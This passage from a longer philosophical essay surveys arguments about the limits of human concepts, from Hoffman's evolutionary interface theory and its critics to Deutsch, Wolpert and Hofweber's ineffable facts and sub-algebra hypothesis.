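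The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only always chooses the percept with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can at best choose equally well. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only if both strategies favour the same percept. For n percepts, Prakash and colleagues divide n ways to agree by n(n − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives a chance of agreement of 2/(n − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound. The calculation rests on the strong assumption that the two strategies' favourites are unrelated. If only one state could produce each percept, for instance, the two strategies would always agree.

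Prakash and colleagues also give an example with three foods worth 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 is rare, with a prior probability of 1/7, while the other two have 3/7 each. Given the first of two percepts, the most likely food is the one worth 4. Given the second, the most likely food is the one worth 3, but there is a one in five chance of the food worth 20. A creature using the Truth strategy compares 4 with 3, chooses the first percept and gets 5 on average. A creature using the Fitness-only strategy chooses the second and gets 6.6 on average.

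A creature using Truth does worse here because it acts on its best guess and ignores the chance of something much better. A creature that accurately represented all the possible foods and their probabilities could make the same choice as one using Fitness-only. The theorem is therefore an argument against treating the most likely state as certain, but it does not show that a creature would do better without accurate information about the world.

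Hoffman's simulations address this more directly because they compare different sets of percepts, as in the salt example. Each artificial creature starts with a random rule for how different amounts of a resource look to it. The creatures forage, and those that choose better resources leave more offspring, whose rules sometimes mutate. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark report that accurate perception can die out in such simulations when it competes with perception tuned to payoff.

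### Creatures with more than one goal

In these simulations a creature has only one task, and *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) argues that the results depend on this. A person may want to use the same stick as firewood, a weapon or a walking stick, and percepts that suit one of these goals may be useless for another.

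Their simulations had 11 resource levels and two colours. Each run began with 1,000 creatures and lasted 1,500 generations, with each creature making 100 choices. Following Hoffman, they counted a creature's perception as accurate if every level that looked red was lower than every level that looked green, or the other way round. Creatures could change which colour they preferred when the task changed, but not which levels looked red. At the start, the rules assigning colours to levels were random, and about 99% of them were inaccurate.

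Accurate perception became the most common kind in 8% of runs with only one task, in most runs with 200 possible tasks, and in 97% of runs with 2,000. Even with only two tasks, it prevailed in every run where their payoff functions barely overlapped and in 91% of runs where they overlapped by about half.

The salt example shows why. Suppose that on half of its choices the creature wants salt to store, and the payoff is the level, from 1 to 6. The percepts "good" and "bad" don't help with this task, because good and bad patches both have an average level of 3.5. Over both tasks, a creature with these percepts earns an average of 3.86 per choice, while one that separates levels 1 and 2 from the rest earns 3.97. The only other division that does as well separates levels 5 and 6 from the rest, and none does better. Both of these divisions keep the levels in order. The new task favors accurate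 perception because its payoff rises steadily with the level, but Berke and colleagues got their results without using any such payoffs.

Berke and colleagues assume that percepts stay the same when goals change. Otherwise a creature could have a different interface for each goal, and none of them would have to be accurate. They point out that in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. This shows that knowledge doesn't always change what people see, but whether goals can change it is controversial. Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on their assumption.

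Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He begins with a version of Hoffman's model in which a creature chooses among bananas by their colour, which runs from green through yellow to black. Yellow bananas are the most nutritious. The creature has four percepts, and the best way of assigning them to colours scores 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best way that keeps the colours in order scores 0.48. Part of the difference arises because the creature must always prefer the highest-ranked percept, so a creature that perceives the colours in order chooses black bananas over some yellow ones.

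Martínez argues that Hoffman's result holds only for creatures whose choices depend on a single cue. In his model, inspired by bark beetles, a creature has two possible responses, and each is better in a different context. The creature's perceptual system has no information about the context, so it cannot determine which response is better. It is most useful when it passes on information about the world and leaves the choice to a later stage that has more information. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, find that creatures whose vision is at least partly accurate also do better in Hoffman's model once the environment can change.

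Hoffman and Singh considered creatures with many goals in 2012. They saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more accurate, but said the question would stay open until someone built detailed models. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva gives a mathematical model. He proves that when a creature must use the same percepts for many tasks, and has enough of them, the best percepts distinguish exactly those states of the world that differ in payoff on at least one task. The creature can lump together states that have the same payoff on every task without losing any payoff. Hoffman's result is the special case in which there is only one task.

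The interface theory may also undermine the evidence for itself. Biologists' evidence for evolution comes from fossils, bodies and genes, which are physical objects in space and time. If we learn nothing about what is really there by perceiving such objects, it is unclear why we should believe that perception evolved. In *Debunking interface theory*, Bagwell (2023) argues that Hoffman's case against ordinary perceptual beliefs is self-defeating. Defenders can appeal to Universal Darwinism, the view that selection is an abstract process that could apply to any kind of thing, but Bagwell argues that this leads to a fatal dilemma.

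The appeal does protect the mathematics, since a theorem about competing strategies holds whether or not there are fossils. But applying the theorem to humans requires a reason to think that human perception arose through such a competition, and it is hard to see where that reason could come from except observation. A defender could instead say that the argument shows an inconsistency, because accurate perception would give us evidence for evolution, and evolution would then make accurate perception unlikely. Even if that were right, the inconsistency alone wouldn't settle whether to give up evolution or accurate perception.

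### Perceiving wrongly and lacking a concept

Someone who mistakes a stick for a snake has both concepts and can correct the mistake by looking again. Someone without the concept of a snake couldn't make this mistake, or have the thought that would correct it. A commentary in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* series makes a similar distinction about perception. People's inability to detect X-rays is a limitation, which instruments partly overcome, but it doesn't show that what they do perceive is inaccurate.

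Hoffman presents his result as one about accuracy, but his models also show how selection can leave distinctions out of perception. The creature with the percepts "good" and "bad" correctly perceives which patches are good and which are bad, but it has no percept that distinguishes a patch with very little salt from one with far too much.

The same is true of his critics' models. Most of the creatures that evolved in Berke and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 tasks saw the lower five or six levels as one colour and the rest as the other. They counted as accurate even though they couldn't tell level 1 from level 5. On Dalla Riva's account, a creature can lose any distinction that makes no difference to its tasks without becoming less fit. Both sides therefore have reason to expect evolved perception to leave out whatever never mattered to a creature's ancestors.

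But this is perceptual closure, a limit on what a mind can perceive. It would lead to cognitive closure, a limit on what a mind can conceive, only if human concepts were all copied from perceptions or built from such copies, as Hume thought, and they are not. Even the creature with two percepts could form concepts beyond them if it could remember and reason. It might notice that some bad patches leave it craving salt and others make it thirsty, and conclude that there are two ways for a patch to be bad.

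The theorem is itself an example of thinking that goes beyond perception. Prakash and colleagues describe the world as a set of states with probabilities and payoffs, without requiring those states to be arranged in space or to contain objects. If this description is correct, humans can represent some of the structure behind the interface abstractly. The result therefore applies mainly to concepts people get from perception, and much less to those they can form by other means.

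## How far language, mathematics and instruments extend human concepts

People rely heavily on external aids, such as number words, equations, telescopes and other people, to represent what they cannot perceive unaided. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether these aids could let humans represent any part of the world, or only more of what human minds are already suited to represent.

### What the tools do

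Instruments turn something people cannot perceive into something they can. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel used a prism to spread sunlight into its colours and measured how much each one warmed a thermometer. A thermometer just beyond the red end, where he could see no light, warmed more than any in the visible colours. Herschel couldn't see infrared radiation, but he could read its effect on the thermometer. Boudry and colleagues similarly describe X-ray film, Geiger counters and gravitational-wave detectors as translating physical processes into a form our senses can handle.

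To get from the thermometer reading to a concept of infrared, Herschel had to suppose that invisible rays were warming the thermometer and that a prism bends these rays, as it does light. Someone with no idea that could explain the reading would have learned only that the thermometer got warm.

Notation lets people reason about things they cannot picture. Probably no one can visualise a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. But we can write the corners of a square as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and those of a cube as the eight ways of filling three places with 0 or 1. Adding a fourth place gives the tesseract's 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one place, so four edges meet at each corner. Each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. By Pythagoras's theorem, the longest diagonal is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 times as long as an edge.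 The same rules work in a hundred dimensions, where the longest diagonal is ten times as long as an edge.

Notation also saves memory. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, argues that this limit has pushed mathematicians to invent more compact notation. For example, a long list of linear equations with many unknowns can be written as A**x** = **b**, where A is the table of coefficients. Sorting things into groups has a similar effect. Someone who can compare only ten things at a time can find any one of a million items in six steps, reading at most 60 labels, if the items are sorted into groups of ten, then groups of ten of those groups, and so on.

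Savings like these don't make an ineffable fact expressible, because the definition of an ineffable fact already allows unlimited time and memory. A**x** = **b** means the same as the separate equations. But mathematicians who get stuck sometimes invent a new concept as well as a shorter notation. They had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, but couldn't find one that solved every equation of the fifth. This led them to study which ways of rearranging an equation's solutions preserve the algebraic relations among them. These rearrangements form a group, a concept mathematicians have since applied to many other kinds of symmetry.

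Division of labour lets a group understand a theory that no member fully understands. In 2015, the two main teams at the CERN laboratory's collider published their combined measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. Some physicists build detectors, others write software to sort the collisions, and others calculate what a decaying Higgs boson should leave behind. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, but that the scientific community does.

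This example concerns knowledge more than concepts. Any physicist on the team can think that the Higgs boson exists, but none of them alone has all the evidence and theory behind that claim. We would have better evidence that collaboration extends human concepts if a group could have a thought that none of its members could have, but it is unclear who would be thinking it.

### The case that tools have no known limit

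Boudry and colleagues cite these tools to argue against "mysterians", who think that some problems are permanently beyond human minds. They start from Vlerick's objection that a brain with tools has different limits from a bare brain. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that humans evolved among slow, midsize objects in weak gravity, and conclude that they will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed much since.

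People can also combine tools, and use what they learn from one to understand the next. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system. The idea that planets circle the sun had itself once been hard to understand, and Newton had explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Boudry and colleagues think nobody can say where this process will stop, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a few fixed things, while humans with their tools are more like programmable computers.

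Some writers expect any limit to be gradual, with each advance taking more work than the last but progress never becoming impossible at a particular point. Mathematics seems to fit this pattern. In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, Ruelle (2022) notes that a 255-page proof seemed very long in 1963, whereas the classification of finite simple groups, dated 2004, runs to between 10,000 and 20,000 pages. He thinks that humans can properly understand only a rather limited part of what follows from the axioms. Computers can check proofs that are too long for anyone to take in, and AI systems now find new proofs. But even the longest proof consists of symbols people know, so the limit Ruelle describes is one of time and memory, not of concepts.

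The story of the alien anthropologists is a good reply to anyone who infers from human evolution that people can never understand a particular subject. It is weaker evidence about how far tools can extend human understanding in general, because examples such as curved space-time come from the subjects people have managed to understand. If some part of the world were beyond every human tool, people might not know that they had failed to understand it.

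### Wolpert's questions

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) takes seriously the possibility that human concepts are too limited to represent parts of the world. The early questions in his 12-question essay concern why humans can do science at all. Wolpert suggests that people used their tools to make better tools, including tools for thinking, and that this feedback gave them abilities far beyond what survival demanded.

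He doubts, however, that the feedback has given people any wholly new kind of mental ability. It may only have enlarged the abilities they started with. If so, people could combine tools forever without reaching everything, just as adding even numbers never produces an odd one.

Wolpert then asks whether the form of human mathematics limits it. Every mathematical statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set. Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists formulate their theories in mathematics. Human language has the same form, which other writers have considered lucky because it makes language so well suited to logic. Wolpert suspects instead that people simply cannot conceive of anything their language and mathematics leave out. Similarly, ants might have a theory that described the world through pheromone trails and covered everything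 ants can detect.

Wolpert's central question is whether understanding reality requires something that is as basic as the idea of a question but that humans can never imagine. A single-celled paramecium cannot ask a question, let alone answer one. He also asks what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long or weren't sequences at all.

Finally, he asks whether people can find out what they cannot conceive, and gives only a partial answer. People can never rule out that something inconceivable exists, because it might be affecting them without their noticing. In practice, they can't establish that it does exist either. But he thinks they might learn more by building computers that can do what no present computer could, by extending their brains, or by communicating with whales or extraterrestrials. He also expects that within 50 to 100 years humans will create biological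 or artificial beings with far greater mental abilities, and writes that "we can simply ask our question of them."

One difficulty for Wolpert is that a finite string can describe something infinite. The symbol π stands for a number whose digits never end, and mathematicians can prove in a few pages that it is not a fraction. Wolpert replies that mathematicians use ordinary finite sentences to study infinitely long ones, so they refer to these structures without grasping them directly. But people who can refer to something and prove truths about it are representing it. If conceiving of it requires more than that, Wolpert's limit may be a lack of intuitive grasp rather than an inability to represent. Whether there are more facts than finite strings to state them is a separate question.

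*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that language, logic and formulas are all discrete, so they compress a continuous world and lose something. Any one description does leave things out, as a street map leaves out the height of the buildings. It doesn't follow that anything escapes every description, because people can always add another, such as a second map that shows the heights.

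Wolpert's essay is itself made of finite strings, so by its own argument it may miss something that would undermine it. He accepts this and compares himself to mathematicians, who trust their theorems even though Kurt Gödel showed that they cannot prove their own system free of contradictions from within it. This defence is fair, since an argument can be incomplete and still be right. But his argument is better support for the claim that human tools might miss something than for the claim that they do.

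### Whether one mind can simulate any other

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that humans can understand anything that any other being can. He starts from Alan Turing's 1937 argument that a single programmable machine could carry out any algorithmic process, given enough memory and time (Quanta Magazine, 2015). In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that human brains are universal in this sense. If so, their hardware limits them only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase both.

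In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same idea to argue that future AIs would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Turing machines can do things that very simple machines can't, but no machine surpasses Turing machines in the same way, because every machine above a certain threshold can simulate every other, though perhaps much more slowly. People could therefore follow a superior mind in extreme slow motion. If the slowdown were a factor of 10^20, following one second of its thought would take them over three trillion years.

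Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, also think it unlikely that humans could, even in theory, gain more expressive power. They add that in practice human thought faces strong limits on its resources.

Wolpert describes machines that seem to be a counterexample to Aaronson's ceiling. No Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A machine with an "oracle" that supplied the answers could solve problems that no Turing machine can. A stronger oracle would allow it to solve still more, and the series of stronger oracles has no end. Aaronson's ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that nothing in nature works like an oracle. But even if something did, this would not make any fact ineffable, because people can state that a certain program never stops even though they may be unable to find out whether it does.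 Wolpert himself says that he is not concerned with limits he can describe in this way.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might have brains adapted to concepts that ours cannot hold, just as apes' brains cannot hold quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain is a computer that communicates with the rest through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, he argues, so people could add whatever part they lacked.

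This reply seems to prove too much. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, and by that standard apes aren't closed to quantum mechanics either. But cognitive closure is about what a kind of mind can reach by its own procedures for forming concepts, which don't include replacing the mind.

Patel objects that a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle seems to have a little creativity, so perhaps human creativity is limited too. Deutsch answers that the cat is only running a sophisticated program from its genes and cannot create explanations. Even if he is right about cats, it doesn't follow that a creature that can explain some things can explain everything.

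### Running a program and having a concept

Suppose someone has a complete program for an alien's mind and carries it out by hand, with unlimited paper and time. The philosopher John Searle imagined a similar case, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions sensibly by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. In the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, one of Deutsch's critics says that any understanding in such a case belongs to the person and the pencil together, rather than to the person alone. The critic adds that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic but would have no idea what they were for.

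The critic seems to be right, at least if having a concept requires being able to combine it with other concepts. The person with the paper can think that one mark comes after another, but they cannot combine the alien's concept with their own concepts of rain or money.

The simulation could still help them, because they could ask the simulated alien to explain itself in English. This would amount to Hofweber's incommunicability test, with the simulation in place of the alien. If Deutsch is right about brains, people could in principle have such a teacher, but they might not be able to learn what it taught.

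People can also acquire a concept by degrees. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which contestants vault over a canal on a pole. Readers who had never heard of the sport now have a rudimentary concept of it. Boudry and colleagues describe something similar in quantum mechanics, where beginners can do little but trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. People who start by manipulating symbols can therefore come to think with them. The same might happen with an alien theory, as long as it was short enough for a person to practise using it.

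### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring humans any closer to solving it. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, starts from the opposite assumption. He considers it a biological fact that every thinking organism has a limit to what it can understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* also sides with Rees against Deutsch, on evolutionary grounds.

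The two sides start from different assumptions partly because they compare humans with different things. Those who expect permanent limits compare humans with other animals, among which a mind that could understand everything would be an extraordinary exception. A permanent limit would be surprising to those who compare humans with their own ancestors, because people have overcome so many apparent limits. Neither comparison settles the matter, since no other animal has mathematics and the history of science covers only problems that people were able to state.

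The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Someone who says humans will never solve a particular problem, as McGinn does about consciousness, should have to explain why no tool would help. It is less reasonable to ask this of someone who says only that there are probably some facts humans cannot represent, because they cannot say which facts these are and so cannot show that each tool would fail. Deutsch has a burden of proof too, because his claim covers everything that any mind could understand. Boudry and colleagues claim less. They accept that humans may never fully represent some parts of reality, and object only to announcing such a limit in advance.

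## Arguments from simpler minds and from counting facts

No one can give an example of an ineffable fact, but people can sometimes show that a thing exists without being able to point to it. Nobody has more than a few hundred thousand hairs on their head, and London has about nine million people, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs, even if we don't know who they are. Hofweber thinks that general arguments can also support the existence of ineffable facts, though less conclusively. Besides the argument from evolution, he gives one that compares humans with simpler creatures, one about an unexplained coincidence and one that counts facts.

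### The honeybee and the alien

A honeybee can represent where to find nectar, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Hofweber asks us to imagine aliens or gods who relate to humans as humans relate to the bee. They could give examples of facts that are ineffable for us, just as we can for the bee. The argument doesn't require such beings to exist. The crisis would still be real if bees were the cleverest animals on Earth, and any facts that an alien could think and we could not would still be facts if there were no aliens.

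Hofweber also pictures a ladder, on which squirrels can represent more facts than simpler animals, and humans more than squirrels. No creature on the ladder can give an example of what it is missing. Humans may be higher than any other existing creature, but he thinks we need a reason to believe we are at the very top.

In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioglu (2016) considers how much an argument like this can establish. He compares McGinn's version, which uses monkeys, with Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in getting light from the sun and having moons. Reid gave a reason to take the idea seriously, but not a proof. The resemblance also has to be relevant, since one book being worth reading is no reason to read another with a cover of the same colour. McGinn relies on monkey and human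 minds both being biological products, more suited to some tasks than to others. His critics think it matters more that humans, unlike monkeys, have language.

### One threshold or many

The ladder puts bees, squirrels and humans on a single scale, but perhaps only the humans among them can recombine their concepts freely. If so, a threshold separates us from bees and squirrels, and there may be no comparable threshold above us. Comparing other animals to adding machines and humans to programmable computers suggests this, because a better computer may only run the same programs faster.

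Hofweber allows that the bee may have no concepts. Its brain might carry information about nectar much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, without containing anything true or false. He thinks this makes little difference, because aliens might still have thoughts with contents that we cannot represent. But the bee analogy was supposed to make that possibility plausible. If the bee cannot represent the crisis because it has no concepts at all, it is poor evidence that a creature with concepts can be unable to think what another creature can.

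The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel developed the objection from language. In a passage Demircioglu quotes, Dennett assumes that humans can in principle understand every English sentence. He argues that, of all possible books of fewer than 500 pages, one must best state the solution to the problem of free will in short English sentences. People could understand this book, so he doubts that the solution could be beyond their understanding. Kriegel argues that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers. On this view, animals cannot grasp the answers because they cannot understand the questions, so their limits are not evidence about creatures that do understand them.

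However, the best book in Dennett's argument might not contain the solution. Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, points out that no language spoken 1,000 years ago could express quantum mechanics. The best account of the atom in any of those languages would therefore have been wrong or badly incomplete. Dennett could answer that a book can teach its readers new terms, and that a medieval reader with a good enough textbook could have learned physics. This answer is fair, but it works only if explanations in words people already know can eventually teach them any concept.

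Kriegel's principle is plausible for yes-or-no questions but less plausible for questions that ask why. A child can understand the question "Why is the sky blue?" without having the concept of a wavelength, which the answer requires. Even if Kriegel were right about every question people can ask, there might be questions they cannot ask. McGinn suggests in *Interrogative Closure* that humans may lack the concepts for some questions, as many animals presumably do.

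Demircioglu defends the analogy by distinguishing closure that depends on language from closure that does not. For example, many philosophers think people cannot know what echolocation is like for a bat, although they understand the question. A dog presumably can't know this either, and wouldn't be able to even if it could ask the question. If animals have limits of this kind, humans might too, and language would not remove them. But such limits support cognitive closure in McGinn's sense better than they support ineffable facts, since people can at least refer to the bat's experience.

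The threshold view would defeat the analogy only if there were a single threshold. The imaginary mind that could ascribe one property to one object, but could not think "because", had already crossed one, because it had concepts and could recombine them. Yet there was still a kind of fact it could not think. Perhaps there is another threshold that humans have not crossed. The comparison with simpler minds is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

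### An exact match

Hofweber's argument from coincidence, which also supports the argument from evolution, does not depend on other creatures. If humans can represent every fact, something should explain why their minds match the world so exactly. Hofweber considers two possible explanations, either of which would be remarkable luck. The world might happen to be simple enough for us, or human minds might have just reached the point at which there is nothing more to represent, which our ancestors had not yet reached.

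An exact match between the facts and what human concepts can represent would be unsurprising if the facts depended on human minds. But electrons would be much the same if humans had never existed, and the universe existed long before we did, so on this argument an exact match remains unlikely. *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (Hofweber 2023), however, defends a form of idealism on which human minds limit which facts there can be without creating the things those facts are about.

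An exact match can also arise because a few simple tools are sometimes enough to express every possibility. The statements "it is raining" and "it is cold" can each be true or false, which gives four possible situations. A compound of the two, such as "it is raining and it is cold", can be true or false in each situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible compounds, counting those that are true in exactly the same situations as one. Someone who has only "and" and "not" can express all 16. For instance, they can express "it is raining or it is cold" as "it is not the case that it is both not raining and not cold". A creature might acquire "and" and "not" for purely practical reasons, and we wouldn't need luck or idealism to explain why it could express all 16.

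If human concepts are like this, that explains the coincidence. But someone with a slightly different set of tools, "and" and "or" without "not", can express only four of the 16 compounds: that it is raining, that it is cold, that it is both, and that it is at least one of the two. All four are true when it is both raining and cold, so this person can never say that it isn't raining, however many words they use.

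Logicians can prove which sets of connectives are complete because they can list all 16 two-input truth functions without relying on any particular set. Nobody has an independent list of all the facts to compare with human concepts. This gives some support to the argument from coincidence, because anyone who says that humans can represent everything should be able to explain why human concepts are more like "and" and "not", which form a complete set, than like "and" and "or", which don't. Deutsch tries to explain this by claiming that human brains are universal computers, but being able to run any program may not be enough to form every concept.

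### More facts than sentences

The third argument compares the number of facts with the number of sentences. Every English sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite stock. Someone with unlimited time could therefore list all possible sentences, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so that every sentence has a numbered place. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can be listed in this way. Thoughts are countable too if they are finite combinations of a finite stock of concepts.

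The real numbers, which include those with endless decimals such as π, are not countable. Georg Cantor proved this in the nineteenth century. Suppose that someone claims to have a list of all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and that it begins like this:

0.5172…
0.3358…
0.9051…

We can construct a number that is missing from the list by making its first digit after the point differ from the first number's first digit, its second digit differ from the second number's second digit, and so on. We use 6 where the digit on the list is 5, and 5 otherwise. Here the new number begins 0.656. It differs from every number on the list in at least one digit. The same method works on any list, so no list can contain all the real numbers.

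For each real number, there is a different fact that it is a real number. There are therefore uncountably many of these facts but only countably many sentences, so most of the facts have no sentence of their own.

The same sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does, but Hofweber doubts that this answers the counting argument, because it is hard to see how anyone could point to most real numbers. He also generalises the argument. However many facts humans can represent, there is a set with more members, and for each member there is the fact that it belongs to the set.

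The mathematics is correct, but the argument fails once people are allowed to refer to any object. Someone who can think that π is a real number needs only a way of referring to √2 to think that √2 is a real number. The other facts about which numbers are real have the same structure, so people need only a name for each number, which Hofweber's incommunicability test allows them. If "x" names the number, "x is a real number" states the fact.

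The argument still fails with a larger set. Stating that a thing belongs to a set requires only a name for the thing, a name for the set and the concept of belonging. More objects mean more facts of this kind, but people could state them if they had the names.

Nobody could have uncountably many names at once, so allowing this may seem unfair. If "ineffable" meant having no sentence in any actual human language, the argument would prove that there are ineffable facts. But any language made of finite strings has too few sentences to state every fact, whoever speaks it, so the argument doesn't show a limit specific to human minds.

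### Why nobody seems to run into them

Hofweber thinks that if one of the other arguments is right and ineffable facts exist, it is puzzling that we never seem to come across one. People cannot think or state an ineffable fact, but they might encounter it in another way. For example, someone might open a door and see something so strange that they realised no human concept applied to it. Perhaps this never happens because people can see only what they have concepts for, as Kant may have thought. Even so, scientists might regularly find that the answer to a question lay beyond what humans can represent.

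Hofweber describes a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with "b". It could think about bees and bread, but not honey or flour. It would keep seeing things it had no concept for and finding questions whose answers it couldn't state. Humans don't seem to notice limits in their own concepts this way.

In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, on the Blog of the APA, Hofweber argues that the comparison with animals suggests ineffable facts are neither rare nor confined to unusual subjects such as art or consciousness. A squirrel might live on the windowsill of the Athens unemployment office, surrounded by facts about the economic crisis that it cannot represent. If our situation is similar, ineffable facts could be all around us.

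People may also run into their limits without recognising them. Boudry and colleagues think a limit is more likely to show up as a gradual slowdown than as a sudden stop. If so, a problem whose solution is ineffable might look just like one that is merely very hard.

### Integers among the fractions

Hofweber's own solution starts by imagining that the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …) can think and talk about one another. They have a name for each integer and know how to add, subtract and multiply, but they have no concept of division. Each of these three operations on integers gives an integer, which they can name, so they never reach a fraction, however long the calculation. Mathematicians say that the integers are closed under these operations. The positive whole numbers are not closed under subtraction, because 4 − 7 is −3.

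Suppose the world these integers live in also contains all the fractions, including infinitely many between 2 and 3, some as close to 2 as one likes. The integers never notice any of them. They can state the answer to every question they can ask, so it seems obvious to them that only integers exist. They would also satisfy Kriegel's principle that whoever understands a question understands its possible answers, so a mind can satisfy that principle and still miss most of its world.

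If they had a name for just one new number, ½, they could discover some of what they are missing. Multiplying ½ by itself repeatedly would give them ¼ and then ⅛, and they could add these to get fractions such as ⅝. But every denominator would be a power of two, so they would never get to ⅓. With division, they could reach every fraction.

A sub-algebra is a part of a larger system that is closed under the system's operations, as the integers are a part of the fractions closed under addition and multiplication. Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts humans can represent form a part of reality closed under relations such as cause and explanation. If so, people who can represent an event can also represent its cause, and people who can represent a fact can also represent what explains it. Asking why something happened would therefore never lead them to a fact they could not represent.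 Hofweber adds that such a system would be stable, because a mind that could already represent the causes and explanations it looked for would have little need to develop further.

The hypothesis needs exceptions, because if there are ineffable facts, we can ask what they all are but cannot state the answer. Hofweber therefore says only that we can state the answers to nearly all the questions we can ask. We may still be unable to find out which answers are right, as with the question about the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

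The integers can't represent anything outside their system partly because Hofweber, for the sake of the example, gives them a weak language without words like "some" and "every". If they had such words, they could ask whether some number gives 1 when added to itself. They would answer no, but they would have described the missing number, and could name it and work out how it should behave. If they could also think about pairs of integers, they could represent ½ as the pair (1, 2) and calculate with it, as a computer with no built-in fractions does.

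Humans have all these resources and have used them to introduce negative numbers, fractions and much else. If people are confined to a closed part of reality, then methods that would free the integers must be unable to free people. The example shows that a mind could be limited without noticing, but it gives little reason to think that a mind as flexible as ours would stay limited.

### Questions about everything

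If the sub-algebra hypothesis is true, it makes almost no difference to ordinary inquiry. Someone who asks why a car won't start, or what killed the dinosaurs, is asking for the cause of something that people can represent, so the answer is also something people can represent. Most of science is like this. There could be ineffable facts about the car, but we wouldn't need them to explain why it won't start.

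Questions about the whole of reality, such as whether everything is material, raise a different problem. People can state both materialism, the view that everything is material, and its denial, so they can represent the right answer. But they have to judge from the part of reality they can represent, and the rest may be different. Suppose integers could think and asked whether everything was an integer. They would confidently say yes, and they would be wrong. Hofweber concludes that people should be humble about such claims but keep investigating them.

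Hofweber distinguishes this from ordinary scepticism. Someone who sees that everyone in a room is sitting down cannot rule out that an invisible person is standing in the corner, but they have no reason to think so, and the possibility need not worry them. Hofweber thinks ineffable facts should affect our confidence because we have positive reasons to believe in them. How humble we should be therefore depends on how good those reasons are. The counting argument adds nothing to them, which leaves mainly the comparison with simpler minds, the argument from coincidence and the argument from evolution.

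A claim about everything can still be true if some facts are ineffable. The integers would be right to conclude that everything in their world is a number, because fractions are numbers too. Similarly, all the facts that humans cannot represent might be about matter. Hofweber says we cannot tell which questions about the whole of reality ineffable facts affect.

### What could count as evidence

The sub-algebra hypothesis predicts that people will hardly ever run into an ineffable fact, but so does the view that there aren't any. The fact that we don't run into them therefore doesn't help us choose between the two. It does count against a third possibility, that there are ineffable facts and nothing in particular hides them.

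Suppose someone starts out thinking these three views equally likely, and so is two-thirds confident that there are ineffable facts. Suppose also that if such facts existed and nothing hid them, there would be only a one in ten chance that we would never have noticed one, while on each of the other two views we were certain not to. The three views then have weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and the two that include ineffable facts account for 1.1 of the total 2.1. This person's confidence that there are ineffable facts should therefore fall from 67% to about 52%. The numbers are invented, but on any assumptions of this kind, our never having noticed an ineffable fact makes such facts somewhat less likely, even though it makes the sub-algebra hypothesis more likely.

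The sub-algebra hypothesis is easier to test on its claim that human concepts are closed under cause and explanation. An event that people could describe but whose cause they could not represent would be a counterexample. McGinn believes that consciousness is a case like this. As Vlerick describes his view, we know that the brain causes consciousness, but we cannot form a concept of the property that explains how. If McGinn is right, the search for an explanation has led people directly to a property they cannot represent, which should hardly ever happen if the hypothesis is true.

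The comparison with animals is also a problem for the hypothesis. If the crisis closed the Athens unemployment office, and people stopped dropping crumbs outside, the squirrel could notice that there was less food. But it could not represent the cause, so what squirrels can represent is not closed under causes. If we really stand to some possible being as the squirrel stands to us, some of the events we notice should have ineffable causes too. Anyone who uses the comparison to show that there are ineffable facts needs to explain why it doesn't apply here.

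Such an event might look to us like chance, or like a regularity that nobody could explain. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen gives off, but nobody could explain it until physicists developed quantum ideas. The sub-algebra hypothesis concerns the concepts humans could form, not just those they have at a given time, so Balmer's formula doesn't refute it. That also makes a decisive counterexample hard to recognise, because an explanation missing today may only require a concept that someone will form later.

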